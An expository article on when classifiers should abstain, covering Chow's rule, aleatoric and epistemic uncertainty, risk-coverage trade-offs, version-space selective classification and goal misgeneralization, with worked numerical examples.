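# Abstaining because labels are noisy and abstaining because hypotheses disagree

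## What are the two reasons for a predictor to abstain?

A predictor is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an answer, such as the name of an object. Most machine-learning predictors answer every time, even on inputs where they are likely to be wrong. A predictor with a reject option may also abstain, which means declining to answer and either taking a stated penalty or handing the case to someone else, usually a human expert. Two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970, are among the earliest studies of this option. The option matters most where errors have serious consequences. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives medical diagnosis and engineering as examples.

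A predictor may abstain for two reasons. The outcome may be uncertain even to someone who knows the true probabilities, as with a fair coin. Or the outcome may be definite, but several rules fit the data and disagree about it. The two situations can look alike from the outside, because in both the predictor has no good reason to prefer one answer. They call for different responses because one well-chosen example may be enough to eliminate a wrong rule, while further study of a fair coin won't improve the next guess.

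### Inputs, hypotheses and loss

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) uses the standard setup of supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from examples with known answers. Each example pairs an input $x$ with a label $y$, the correct answer for that input. The pairs are drawn independently from a probability distribution $P$, called the training distribution, which the learner does not know. A hypothesis $h$ is a candidate rule that maps each input to either a single label or a probability for each label. The learner searches a class of hypotheses for one that predicts well.

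A loss function $\ell(h(x), y)$ measures how bad the answer $h(x)$ is when the correct label is $y$. The simplest is zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The aim is a low expected loss over $P$, but the learner can compute only the average loss on its training examples. Two hypotheses that give the same answer on every training example therefore have the same training loss, however much they differ elsewhere.

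For a predictor that may abstain, one number is not enough, since a program that never answers never errs. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe such a predictor as a pair $(f,g)$. The classifier $f$ supplies the answers, and the selection function $g$ determines when to give them: the predictor answers if $g(x)=1$ and abstains if $g(x)=0$. (Values in between are possible too, and then the predictor answers with probability $g(x)$.) Coverage is the share of inputs on which the predictor answers:

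$$\Phi(f,g)=\mathbb{E}[g(X)]$$

Risk is the average loss on the inputs that it answers:

$$R(f,g)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\Phi(f,g)}$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ stand for an input and its label drawn at random from $P$. Suppose a predictor receives 100 photographs, answers on 80 of them and gets 4 of those wrong. Its coverage is 0.8 and its risk under zero-one loss is 4/80, or 0.05. If it guessed between two labels on the other 20, it would make about ten more mistakes, and its risk at full coverage would be about 0.14. Abstaining lowers the risk but leaves 20 photographs unanswered. El-Yaniv and Wiener call this the risk-coverage trade-off.

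These definitions don't specify how to choose $g$. A popular choice is a confidence threshold, which answers only when a single trained model's probability for its top answer exceeds a fixed value. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) states the rule more generally, allowing other confidence scores in place of the top probability. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if wrong answers tend to have lower scores than right ones. Whether they do depends a good deal on why the answers are wrong.

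### The tank parable

A well-known story illustrates both reasons for abstaining. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, repeats a version from Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) in which the US Army built a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American tanks. The network did so well on so few photographs that the researchers grew suspicious. They found that every photograph of a Soviet tank came from a sunny day and every photograph of an American tank from a cloudy one, and that the network was sorting the photographs by brightness.

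This story is a parable and probably never happened. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many contradictory versions. In some the network separates Soviet tanks from American ones, in others forest with tanks from forest without, and the giveaway may be the weather, the time of day or the way someone developed the film. The essay suggests that the story probably began with a question Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s, and it recommends using real examples instead. That is fair advice for anyone who wants evidence, since the story doesn't show how often networks fail in this way. Taylor and colleagues include a report from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich about a classifier in his laboratory. It learned to tell types of bugs apart by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides, because the staff had made the slides for each type on different days.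 The tank story is still an excellent illustration, because it needs only two hypotheses.

One hypothesis, "tank type", labels a photograph by the shape of the vehicle. The other, "brightness", labels bright pictures "Soviet" and dark ones "American". Both label every training photograph correctly.

Another photograph might be so blurred and washed out that no expert could judge it. Suppose half of all photographs that look exactly like it show Soviet tanks and half show American tanks. Someone who knew that proportion could still only guess. This is label noise, the variation in the correct answer that remains even for someone who has the full input and knows the true probabilities. The two hypotheses do not conflict here, because neither shape nor brightness gives any hint and both lead to even odds.

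Any expert would correctly label a sharp photograph of a Soviet tank under a cloudy sky, so there is no label noise. But the tank-type hypothesis predicts "Soviet", the brightness hypothesis predicts "American", and the training photographs don't favor either hypothesis.

| Photograph | "Tank type" | "Brightness" | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank in sun (training) | Soviet | Soviet | Soviet |
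| American tank under cloud (training) | American | American | American |
| Blurred beyond judgment | Even odds | Even odds | Even odds |
| Sharp, Soviet tank under cloud | Soviet | American | Soviet |
| Sharp, American tank in sun | American | Soviet | American |

Each reason to abstain has its own classical rule. For label noise, Chow's rule compares the expected loss of the best answer with the penalty for abstaining. For disagreement, the version space rule abstains wherever the hypotheses that fit all the data give different answers. Taylor and colleagues want something closer to the version space rule from a tank classifier. It should recognize that the training set contains no Soviet tanks under cloud, and ask the user. A single label for an American tank in sun would then rule out the brightness hypothesis.

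The literature on the reject option divides the reasons for abstaining differently. Hendrickx and colleagues separate ambiguity rejection, for regions where the model cannot recover the relation between input and label, from novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike the training examples. The blurred photograph is clearly a case of ambiguity rejection, but the Soviet tank under cloud fits neither category well. The survey lists two causes of ambiguity, a label that varies for the same input and a true rule outside the hypothesis class, and neither applies to the tank. The tank photograph is not obviously novel either, since the training set has plenty of Soviet tanks and clouds and lacks only the combination.

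### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The two sources of doubt are usually called aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a person who knows no Swahili, who may be just as unsure whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail" as whether a coin will land heads or tails. The uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric because it comes from the random process itself, while the uncertainty about the word is epistemic because it comes from the person's ignorance and can be removed by looking the word up. In machine learning, epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which hypothesis is true.

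Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, express both in units of loss, which makes them comparable. Let $h^*$ be the best possible predictor, the one that knows the true probabilities. Aleatoric uncertainty at an input $x$ is the expected loss that even this predictor would suffer:

$$r^*(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y\mid x)}[\ell(y,h^*(x))]$$

Regret is the actual predictor's loss minus the best predictor's loss, and epistemic uncertainty is the expected regret. Since the true hypothesis is unknown, the learner takes this expectation over all the hypotheses that remain possible, weighting each by its probability. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) lists regret, coverage and risk among the quantities that matter when a model is deployed.

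Suppose a learner gives equal weight to tank type and brightness. On the blurred photograph, its expected zero-one loss is 1/2 whichever label it picks. The best predictor would have the same expected loss, so the regret is zero and all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. On the photograph of the Soviet tank under cloud, the learner's expected loss is also 1/2, but a predictor using the right hypothesis would have zero loss. The expected regret is therefore 1/2, and all of the uncertainty is epistemic. Total uncertainty is 1/2 for both photographs, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases.

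Many texts instead define the pair by whether more data would help. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, describe epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data", and aleatoric uncertainty as noise in the observations that more data would not remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the same criterion but ask what "reducible" means. In one of their examples, two classes overlap when the data record a single feature but separate completely when a second is added, so what counts as label noise depends on what the input contains. Similarly, adding an infrared image to the blurred photograph might reveal the type of tank.

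Defining epistemic uncertainty as the reducible kind also raises a difficulty. A million more photographs from the same source, with Soviet tanks in sun and American tanks under cloud, would not help decide between the two hypotheses. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves from a similar case that the reducibility definition is inconsistent with the field's standard measure of epistemic uncertainty. The proper test of the definition comes when the hypotheses are goals. Until then, it is safer to use "epistemic" to mean uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, and to treat reducibility separately.

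### When the hypotheses are goals

A goal, or objective, is a hypothesis about which outcomes or actions are wanted. Such hypotheses come up mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns to act by collecting rewards. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" lead to nearly the same behavior. If the cheese never leaves the corner during training, the agent cannot tell from the rewards which of the two goals is wanted.

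This is goal ambiguity, where the training data fit several objectives that lead to different actions elsewhere. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies, or rules for acting, under every training distribution. A maze with the cheese away from the corner is a distinguishing input, meaning an input where objectives that agree throughout training lead to different actions. It plays the same role as the Soviet tank under cloud.

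Goal ambiguity in the training data can lead to goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible in the new setting. Their agents in the video game CoinRun went skillfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. Ambiguous training data does not always lead to misgeneralization, because the agent may happen to learn the intended goal.

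*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and adds the condition that the system must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting. In one example, an agent learned to visit colored spheres in the right order, with an expert bot to show the way. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent still got around the obstacles well, but it followed the anti-expert and ran up negative rewards, even though it could observe them. Its competence made the result worse, because standing still or moving at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability.

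In the same paper, Shah and colleagues gave the 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions, each with exactly two unknown variables whose values the model had to request. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked for the value of 6 before it gave the answer. Its behavior fitted the goal "ask at least once, then compute", which had matched the intended goal in all ten examples. For Shah and colleagues, it is enough that a system's behavior amounts to performing the wrong task well, and the system need not represent such a goal internally or want anything.

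The tank parable suggests abstaining on distinguishing inputs and asking a person what is wanted. This raises two questions. The first is which kind of uncertainty goal ambiguity is, since the intended goal may be definite even though more of the same training will never reveal it. The second is why a confident model can miss the ambiguity. A network that has learned to classify tanks by brightness may give "American" a very high probability for a Soviet tank under a dark sky, so a confidence threshold would not make it abstain.

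## When should a predictor abstain if it knows the true probabilities?

A predictor that knows the true probabilities faces only label noise, and it can calculate the expected loss of each choice in advance. In 1957, C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation solved this problem for machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on checks. Worn print and electrical noise can make one numeral look like another, so the machines needed a way to reject doubtful characters. In a paper that Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, Chow assigned a loss to each possible outcome and derived the rule with the lowest expected loss.

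### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of $c$. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the true probability of label $y$ for input $x$, and $m(x)=\max_y p(y\mid x)$ be the probability of the most likely label.

If the predictor answers $y$, it is wrong with probability $1-p(y\mid x)$, and this is also the expected cost of the answer. The cheapest answer is therefore the most likely label, with an expected cost of $1-m(x)$. Abstaining costs $c$ whatever the label turns out to be. The predictor should answer when

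$$1-m(x)\le c,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad m(x)\ge 1-c$$

and abstain otherwise. When the two sides are equal, both choices cost the same and the predictor may do either.

Under zero-one loss, $1-m(x)$ equals $r^*(x)$, the aleatoric uncertainty defined earlier, so Chow's rule abstains wherever the aleatoric uncertainty exceeds the penalty for abstaining. Stated this way, the rule also covers other loss functions. Chow allowed some errors to count more than others, since reading a four as a nine may do more harm than reading it as an asterisk.

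Comparing the expected cost of answering with the cost of abstaining separately for each input minimizes the total expected cost, because the total is an average over inputs and the choice at one input doesn't affect the cost at another. A predictor that knows the true probabilities should apply the same rule to rare and common inputs, since an input's frequency multiplies both costs by the same factor.

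The number $c$ is the cost of abstaining as a fraction of the cost of an error. If a misread check costs $50 to correct and a clerk can read a rejected one for $1, then $c$ is 0.02 and the machine should answer only when the top probability is at least 0.98. Chow's 1957 design applies this threshold without computing the probability directly. For each character, the machine multiplies the probability of the observed signal given that character by how common the character is. A separate rejection channel multiplies the sum of these products by $1-c$. The machine then picks the largest output, so it names a character only if that character's product is at least $1-c$ times the sum.

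With two labels, abstaining can reduce the expected loss only if the loss for abstaining, $c$, is below 1/2. The more likely label always has a probability of at least 1/2, so predicting it gives an expected loss of at most 1/2. If $c$ is greater than 1/2, abstaining is always worse, and if $c$ is exactly 1/2, it can at best tie, when both labels are equally likely. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Learning with Rejection*, therefore consider only values of $c$ between 0 and 1/2. The limit is higher when there are more labels. For example, if a classifier for the ten digits gives its top choice a probability of only 0.3, answering has an expected loss of 0.7, so it should abstain even if $c$ is 0.6.

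For the blurred tank photograph, which has even odds, the rule calls for abstaining at any cost below 1/2. It never abstains on the sharp photograph of a Soviet tank under cloud, because a predictor with the true probabilities already knows that the label is "Soviet". (Nor would a rule based on regret ever abstain here, since this predictor has no regret on any input.)

### An example with three inputs

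Suppose abstaining incurs a loss of 0.2 and three inputs, A, B and C, are equally common. Under Chow's rule, the predictor answers when the most likely label has a probability of at least 0.8.

| Input | Probability of top label | Cost of answering | Cost of abstaining | Chow's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.20 | Answer |
| B | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Abstain |
| C | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.20 | Abstain |

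A predictor that always answers has an average loss of $(0.02+0.30+0.45)/3$, or about 0.257. Chow's rule has an average loss of $(0.02+0.20+0.20)/3=0.14$, with a coverage of one third and a risk of 0.02. Abstaining on every case would give an average loss of 0.20.

Chow's rule abstains on input B, which may be surprising because B's top label is right more than twice as often as it is wrong. Answering on B and abstaining only on C, which is nearly a coin toss, gives an average loss of about 0.173 per case. This is better than always answering but worse than Chow's rule.

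If A made up 98% of cases and B and C 1% each, the decisions would be the same. Coverage would rise to 0.98 and the average loss would fall to about 0.024, but only because the easy input would be more common.

Chow's 1970 paper added a relation between errors and rejections. Let $R(t)$ be the share of cases that the predictor rejects if it abstains wherever answering would cost more than $t$. The share of all cases that it answers wrongly is then

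$$E(t)=-\int_0^t u\,dR(u)$$

In the example, a predictor with $t=0$ rejects everything. It starts answering on A when $t$ rises past 0.02, which adds $0.02/3$ to the error rate, and on B when $t$ passes 0.30, which adds $0.30/3$. At $t=0.35$ the error rate is about 0.107. The rejection rates alone determine this number, so computing it doesn't require checking answers against true labels.

### Fixing a risk or a coverage instead of a cost

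The cost $c$ can be hard to state. A hospital may have no good way to express a missed tumor in hours of a radiologist's time, but it knows how many scans its radiologists can read in a day. It could therefore fix a minimum coverage and minimize the risk. A regulator might fix a maximum risk and maximize the coverage. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) calls methods that start from costs "learning to reject" and methods that start from a risk or a coverage "selective prediction".

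Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, prove that all three formulations lead to the same kind of rule. The predictor gives the answer with the lowest expected loss, and it decides whether to answer by comparing that loss, $r^*(x)$, with a threshold $\alpha$:

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } r^*(x)<\alpha\\ \nu & \text{if } r^*(x)=\alpha\\ 0 & \text{if } r^*(x)>\alpha\end{cases}$$

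At the threshold, the predictor answers with some probability $\nu$. Chow's 1957 paper already contained a version of this result, deriving the same rule by minimizing the error rate for a given rejection rate.

Any rule that doesn't answer inputs in order of expected loss, lowest first, can be improved. Suppose a predictor answers on some inputs but abstains on others with lower expected loss. If it instead abstained on some of the first group and answered on an equally probable share of the second, its coverage would stay the same and its risk would fall.

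In the three-input example, a minimum coverage of two thirds means answering on A and B, with a risk of 0.16. A maximum risk of 0.1 is more interesting. Answering on A alone gives a risk of 0.02, which leaves some room, but adding all of B would raise it to 0.16. The best rule answers on A every time and on B with probability 0.4:

$$\frac{0.02+0.4\times0.30}{1+0.4}=0.1$$

Coverage is then about 0.47. The limit applies to the average risk, so the predictor answers some cases of B even though each of those answers has a 30% chance of being wrong, three times the limit.

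Under these two formulations, the frequency of the inputs doesn't change the order in which the rule accepts them, but it does affect where the rule stops. If A were twice as common as B and as C, the same limit on risk would let the predictor answer B with probability 0.8. Franc and colleagues note that with a fixed cost, the threshold is that cost.

To meet a coverage or risk target, a predictor therefore doesn't need the exact value of $r^*(x)$. Any score that ranks inputs in the same order will do, as long as the cutoff is right.

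### Replacing true probabilities with estimates

All of these results assume that $p(y\mid x)$ is known, which it almost never is. Chow conceded that the noise is usually hard to estimate realistically. Practitioners usually threshold a model's confidence instead, which amounts to applying Chow's rule as though one trained model's probabilities were true. Hendrickx and colleagues call this a dependent rejector because it relies on the predictor's output, and they point out that its quality depends heavily on the quality of the confidence measure.

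An error in an estimated probability matters only if it moves the estimate across the threshold, $1-c$. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) observe in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that when $c$ is 0.2, it makes no difference whether a label's probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because the predictor answers in both cases. But if a model gave B's top label a probability of 0.85 instead of 0.70, the predictor would answer instead of abstaining, and its expected loss would be 0.30 instead of 0.20. Because estimates can be unreliable if the model has the wrong form or is very flexible, Charoenphakdee and colleagues instead train one classifier per label to determine only whether that label's probability exceeds $1-c$.

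In *Considerations of Sample and Feature Size*, Foley (1972) generated ten examples for each of two classes, with 28 features per example, and drew both classes from the same distribution. No classifier could do better than chance on new examples. With so few examples, however, a straight line through a two-dimensional projection of the data separated the classes perfectly. A model fitted to those twenty examples might well assign probabilities near 0 or 1 to every input, whereas Chow's rule with the true probabilities would abstain on every input if the penalty for abstaining were below 1/2.

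The relation between errors and rejections offers a partial check on a model's probabilities. Fukunaga and Kessell (1972), in *Application of Optimum Error-Reject Functions*, compare the rejection rates a model predicts with those it produces on unlabeled test data. A large difference means that the model's probabilities are wrong. They also warn that an error rate calculated from rejections comes out too low when the designer has to estimate the model's parameters. Without labels, the calculation relies on the model's own probabilities to measure its mistakes.

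Once the probabilities contain errors, a single threshold may no longer be the best choice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class, which could help if a model is overconfident about only one class. Cortes and colleagues describe a different failure, caused by a restricted class of predictors. In their example, the inputs lie on a line, and the best available predictor places its boundary at one point, with confidence growing with distance from it. The inputs it should reject all lie to one side of another point. No confidence threshold can pick out that region, because a threshold always rejects a band centered on the boundary. They propose learning the rejection rule as a separate function, together with the predictor.

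### How far real classifiers fall short

Rabanser and Papernot measure the combined effect of such problems against an ideal in which the classifier accepts all of its correct answers before any of its wrong ones. If its accuracy at full coverage is $a$, the ideal accuracy at coverage $q$ is 1 when $q\le a$ and $a/q$ when $q>a$. They define the selective classification gap $\Delta(q)$ as the ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy. The earlier predictor with 100 photographs would have an accuracy of about 0.86 at full coverage. At its coverage of 0.8, the ideal accuracy is therefore 1 and the actual accuracy is 0.95, so the gap is 0.05.

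This ideal is stricter than Chow's rule. In the three-input example, the best possible accuracy at a coverage of two thirds is 0.84, even with the true probabilities, while the ideal ordering would reach 1. Reaching 1 would require predicting which individual answers on B would be wrong, and label noise makes this impossible.

For the gap $\hat\Delta(q)$ measured on a finite test set, Rabanser and Papernot give an upper bound with five terms:

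$$\hat\Delta(q)\le\varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}}+\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}+\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}+\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}+\varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$$

The term $\varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}}$ is the label noise among the inputs that the classifier accepts. It accounts for the entire gap of 0.16 in the example, and it would remain if the true probabilities were known. The other terms arise from using a trained model in place of the true probabilities.

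The term $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is large when the model class is too simple to come close to the best classifier. The ranking error $\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}$ is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs. If a model ranked C above B, it would accept A and C at a coverage of two thirds, and its accuracy would be 0.765 instead of 0.84, a ranking error of 0.075. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ comes from having finite data. It shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples, so halving it takes four times as many. The last term, $\varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$, covers imperfect training and any shift between the training data and the data the model is used on.

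These terms can interact, so the bound is more useful as a list of things to investigate than as an exact account. For example, a larger model often improves both the answers and their ranking. At full coverage the gap is zero by definition, however noisy the labels are.

Rabanser and Papernot tested the effect of several terms separately. On an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, adding noise or using a model too simple to follow the curves lowered accuracy at a given coverage. On real photographs, stronger networks came closer to the ideal, and accuracy was lower on the images whose labels human annotators disagreed about most.

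They also tested calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities so that, for example, answers with a stated probability of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, the common method of temperature scaling made the probabilities much more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged. This method divides the model's raw scores by a constant, which barely changes the order of the inputs. Averaging five independently trained networks reduced the gap the most, because it changed the order.

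Calibration matters for abstaining when the threshold comes from a fixed penalty for abstaining, but not when it comes from a coverage target, which depends only on how the model ranks the cases. Suppose an overconfident model gives the top labels of A, B and C probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90. With a penalty of 0.2, it answers all three, and its expected loss is 0.257 per case. Calibration that restored the true probabilities would reduce this loss to 0.14. With a fixed coverage of one third, the model accepts only A both before and after calibration.

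Distribution shift affects both the probabilities and their order. Rabanser and Papernot distorted the crescents, corrupted photographs to varying degrees, and tested a cancer-detection model on images from a different hospital. The gap widened as the shifts grew stronger, and the classifiers became confident in wrong answers. In an extreme case, the brightness classifier from the tank parable would have almost no gap until the weather changed.

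## When should a predictor abstain if several hypotheses fit exact data?

Suppose the labels contain no noise, so each input has one correct label and every training label is correct. Aleatoric uncertainty is then zero everywhere, and a predictor that knew the true probabilities would never need to abstain. A learner with only a few examples may still need to, because several hypotheses can fit those examples and disagree about the next input. The problem is realizable if the true rule is among the hypotheses the learner considers.

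In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) studied programs that output "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". They call a learning algorithm reliable if the program it produces never outputs a wrong "Yes" or "No". A program that always outputs "I don't know" meets this condition without using any examples, so they also require that, with high probability, the program is useful, meaning that it outputs "I don't know" on only a small share of inputs.

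A predictor can keep every candidate rule that fits the examples and abstain unless all of them agree. This method has been used for concepts too complicated to learn in one step, such as who counts as a dependent for income tax. A teacher breaks the concept into parts, such as whether the person is the taxpayer's child or parent, and the learner keeps a separate list of candidates for each part. If the learner then cannot classify an unusual relative, it can identify which part is causing the doubt and request more examples of that part.

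### The consistent selective strategy

El-Yaniv and Wiener analyze the same rule in terms of risk and coverage, for problems with two labels, and call it the consistent selective strategy. Let $V$ be the version space, the set of hypotheses in the class that classify all $m$ training examples correctly. The strategy answers only where $V$ is unanimous:

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } h(x)=h'(x)\text{ for all } h,h'\in V\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

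The classifier $f$ can be any member of $V$, since all members agree wherever $g(x)=1$. The inputs with $g(x)=0$ make up the disagreement region.

For example, let the inputs be the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and let the class contain ten rules, one for each $k$ from 1 to 10. Rule $k$ gives label 1 to inputs from $k$ upwards and label 0 to inputs below $k$. Suppose the two training examples are input 3 with label 0 and input 8 with label 1. The first eliminates the rules with $k\le 3$ and the second eliminates $k=9$ and $k=10$, which leaves the rules $k=4$ to 8.

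| Input | $k=4$ | $k=5$ | $k=6$ | $k=7$ | $k=8$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Answer 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Abstain |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Abstain |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Abstain |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Abstain |
| 8 to 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Answer 1 |

The learner abstains only on 4, 5, 6 and 7. If all eleven inputs are equally common, its coverage after two examples is 7/11, or about 0.64.

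A label for any of the four doubtful inputs would eliminate at least one more rule. If input 5 had label 1, only $k=4$ and $k=5$ would remain, and the learner would abstain only on input 4. Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, accordingly describes an abstention as a request for a label. The same rule appears in active learning, where the learner chooses which labels to request. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2012), in *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification*, show how to turn a method for one problem into a method for the other.

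In the tank parable, the strategy abstains on the two combinations missing from the training set, without measuring how unusual a photograph looks.

### Why it never errs, and why no error-free rule answers more

The strategy never errs. Let $h^*$ be the true rule. It belongs to the class because the problem is realizable, and it fits every training example because the labels are exact, so it is in $V$. The strategy answers on a point $x$ only when all members of $V$ give $x$ the same label, so its answer is $h^*(x)$, which is correct.

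This argument doesn't depend on how common an input is or where it came from, so it holds for strange inputs as well as typical ones. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) relies on this. In its setting, an adversary inserts inputs of its choice into a stream of ordinary ones, and a learner that answers only outside the disagreement region still makes no mistakes.

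The argument needs both assumptions. Suppose the true rule in the example were "1 at input 8 and 0 everywhere else", which is not in the class. The data would be the same, and the five surviving rules would still all give 1 for inputs 9 and 10, although the correct label for both would be 0. A single mislabeled training example can cause similar errors by eliminating the true rule.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no other error-free strategy has larger coverage. Suppose that a strategy answers on an input $x_0$ in the disagreement region. Two surviving hypotheses, $h_1$ and $h_2$, give different labels for $x_0$, and the strategy's answer matches one of them, say $h_1$. But the true rule could be $h_2$, and the distribution could give $x_0$ a small probability $\varepsilon$ and divide the rest among the training inputs. The learner could then draw the same training set, since $h_2$ gives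 those inputs the same labels, and the strategy would give the same answer on $x_0$, which would be wrong. A strategy that must be error-free for every true rule and distribution therefore can't answer anywhere in the disagreement region. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) gives the resulting best possible coverage as 1 minus the probability of the disagreement region.

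The optimality result applies to a learner that must be certain of every answer it gives. The imagined world in the proof can be very improbable, so a learner willing to accept a small chance of error may be able to answer on many more inputs.

It also takes the class of hypotheses as given, although how often the learner abstains depends heavily on that class. If the class in the example contained all $2^{11}$ ways of labeling the eleven inputs, the two examples would not determine the label of any other input, and the learner would abstain on the remaining nine. If the class contained only the rule $k=6$, the learner would answer on every input, but its answers could be wrong if $k$ is not 6. Widening the class makes it more likely to include the true rule, but can enlarge the disagreement region and never shrinks it.

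### How often unanimity fails

A rule that never errs is of little use if it rarely answers. For a finite class $\mathcal{F}$ and a set $\mathcal{X}$ of possible inputs, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training examples, the coverage of the consistent selective strategy satisfies

$$\Phi(f,g)\ge 1-\frac{1}{m}\left((\ln 2)\min\{|\mathcal{F}|,|\mathcal{X}|\}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

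The proof considers any set of hypotheses that disagree among themselves on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The whole set survives only if every training example misses the region where its members disagree, which has a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m\le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $2^{|\mathcal{F}|}$ such sets, so the chance that any of them survives whole is at most $2^{|\mathcal{F}|}e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the term in $|\mathcal{F}|$. (Counting regions of agreement instead of sets of hypotheses gives the term in $|\mathcal{X}|$.)

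The upper bound on the abstention rate shrinks in proportion to $1/m$. With the example's ten rules and $\delta=0.05$, the lower bound on coverage is $1-9.93/m$. This is negative, and therefore useless, for two examples, but it guarantees coverage of about 0.90 after 100 examples and 0.99 after 1,000, for new inputs from the same distribution as the training examples. Unlike the proof that the strategy never errs, this guarantee no longer applies if the distribution changes.

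The limit on how often an error-free learner abstains can be much higher than the limit on how often an ordinary learner errs. El-Yaniv and Wiener quote a standard result that a learner that always answers, using any hypothesis that fits the data, has an error rate of at most $(\ln|\mathcal{F}|+\ln(1/\delta))/m$. With 1,000 hypotheses, at least 1,000 inputs and 1,000 examples, this is about 1%. The limit on abstention for the error-free learner is about 70%, because it grows with the number of hypotheses instead of its logarithm.

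For some classes, abstention is this frequent. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 1,000 rules, each of which gives label 1 to a different input and 0 to the rest. An example with label 0 eliminates only one rule. After seeing 100 different inputs with label 0, the learner must abstain on the other 900, although always answering 0 would be wrong on only one of them. El-Yaniv and Wiener use rules of this kind to prove that their bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

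Threshold rules, such as "1 from $k$ upwards", lead to far fewer abstentions. Goel and colleagues use a symmetry argument that applies to any number of threshold rules, even one for every real number between 0 and 1. A new input falls in the disagreement region only if it lies between the highest training input with label 0 and the lowest with label 1, so it must be closer to the true boundary than every training input on its side. Of the $m+1$ inputs, counting the new one, at most two are the closest on their side, and each of the $m+1$ is equally likely to be the new one. The probability of abstaining is therefore at most $2/(m+1)$, or about 2% after 100 examples. A learner that sees the correct label after each input would abstain, on average, at most about $2\log T$ times over $T$ inputs.

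The number of hypotheses is therefore a poor guide to how often unanimity fails. The right quantity is the star number, which Goel and colleagues describe using one hypothesis $h_0$ as the default. It is the largest $s$ for which there are $s$ inputs and $s$ other hypotheses, each differing from $h_0$ on exactly one of those inputs, and on a different one each time. Thresholds have a star number of 2, since moving the boundary slightly can change only the nearest input on either side. The class of 1,000 rules above has a star number of 999 or more, because a single exception to any one of its rules can occur in hundreds of places. If the star number is finite, an error-free learner abstains at most $s\log T$ times over $T$ ordinary inputs. If it is infinite, some distribution makes the learner abstain on a share of inputs that does not shrink to zero.

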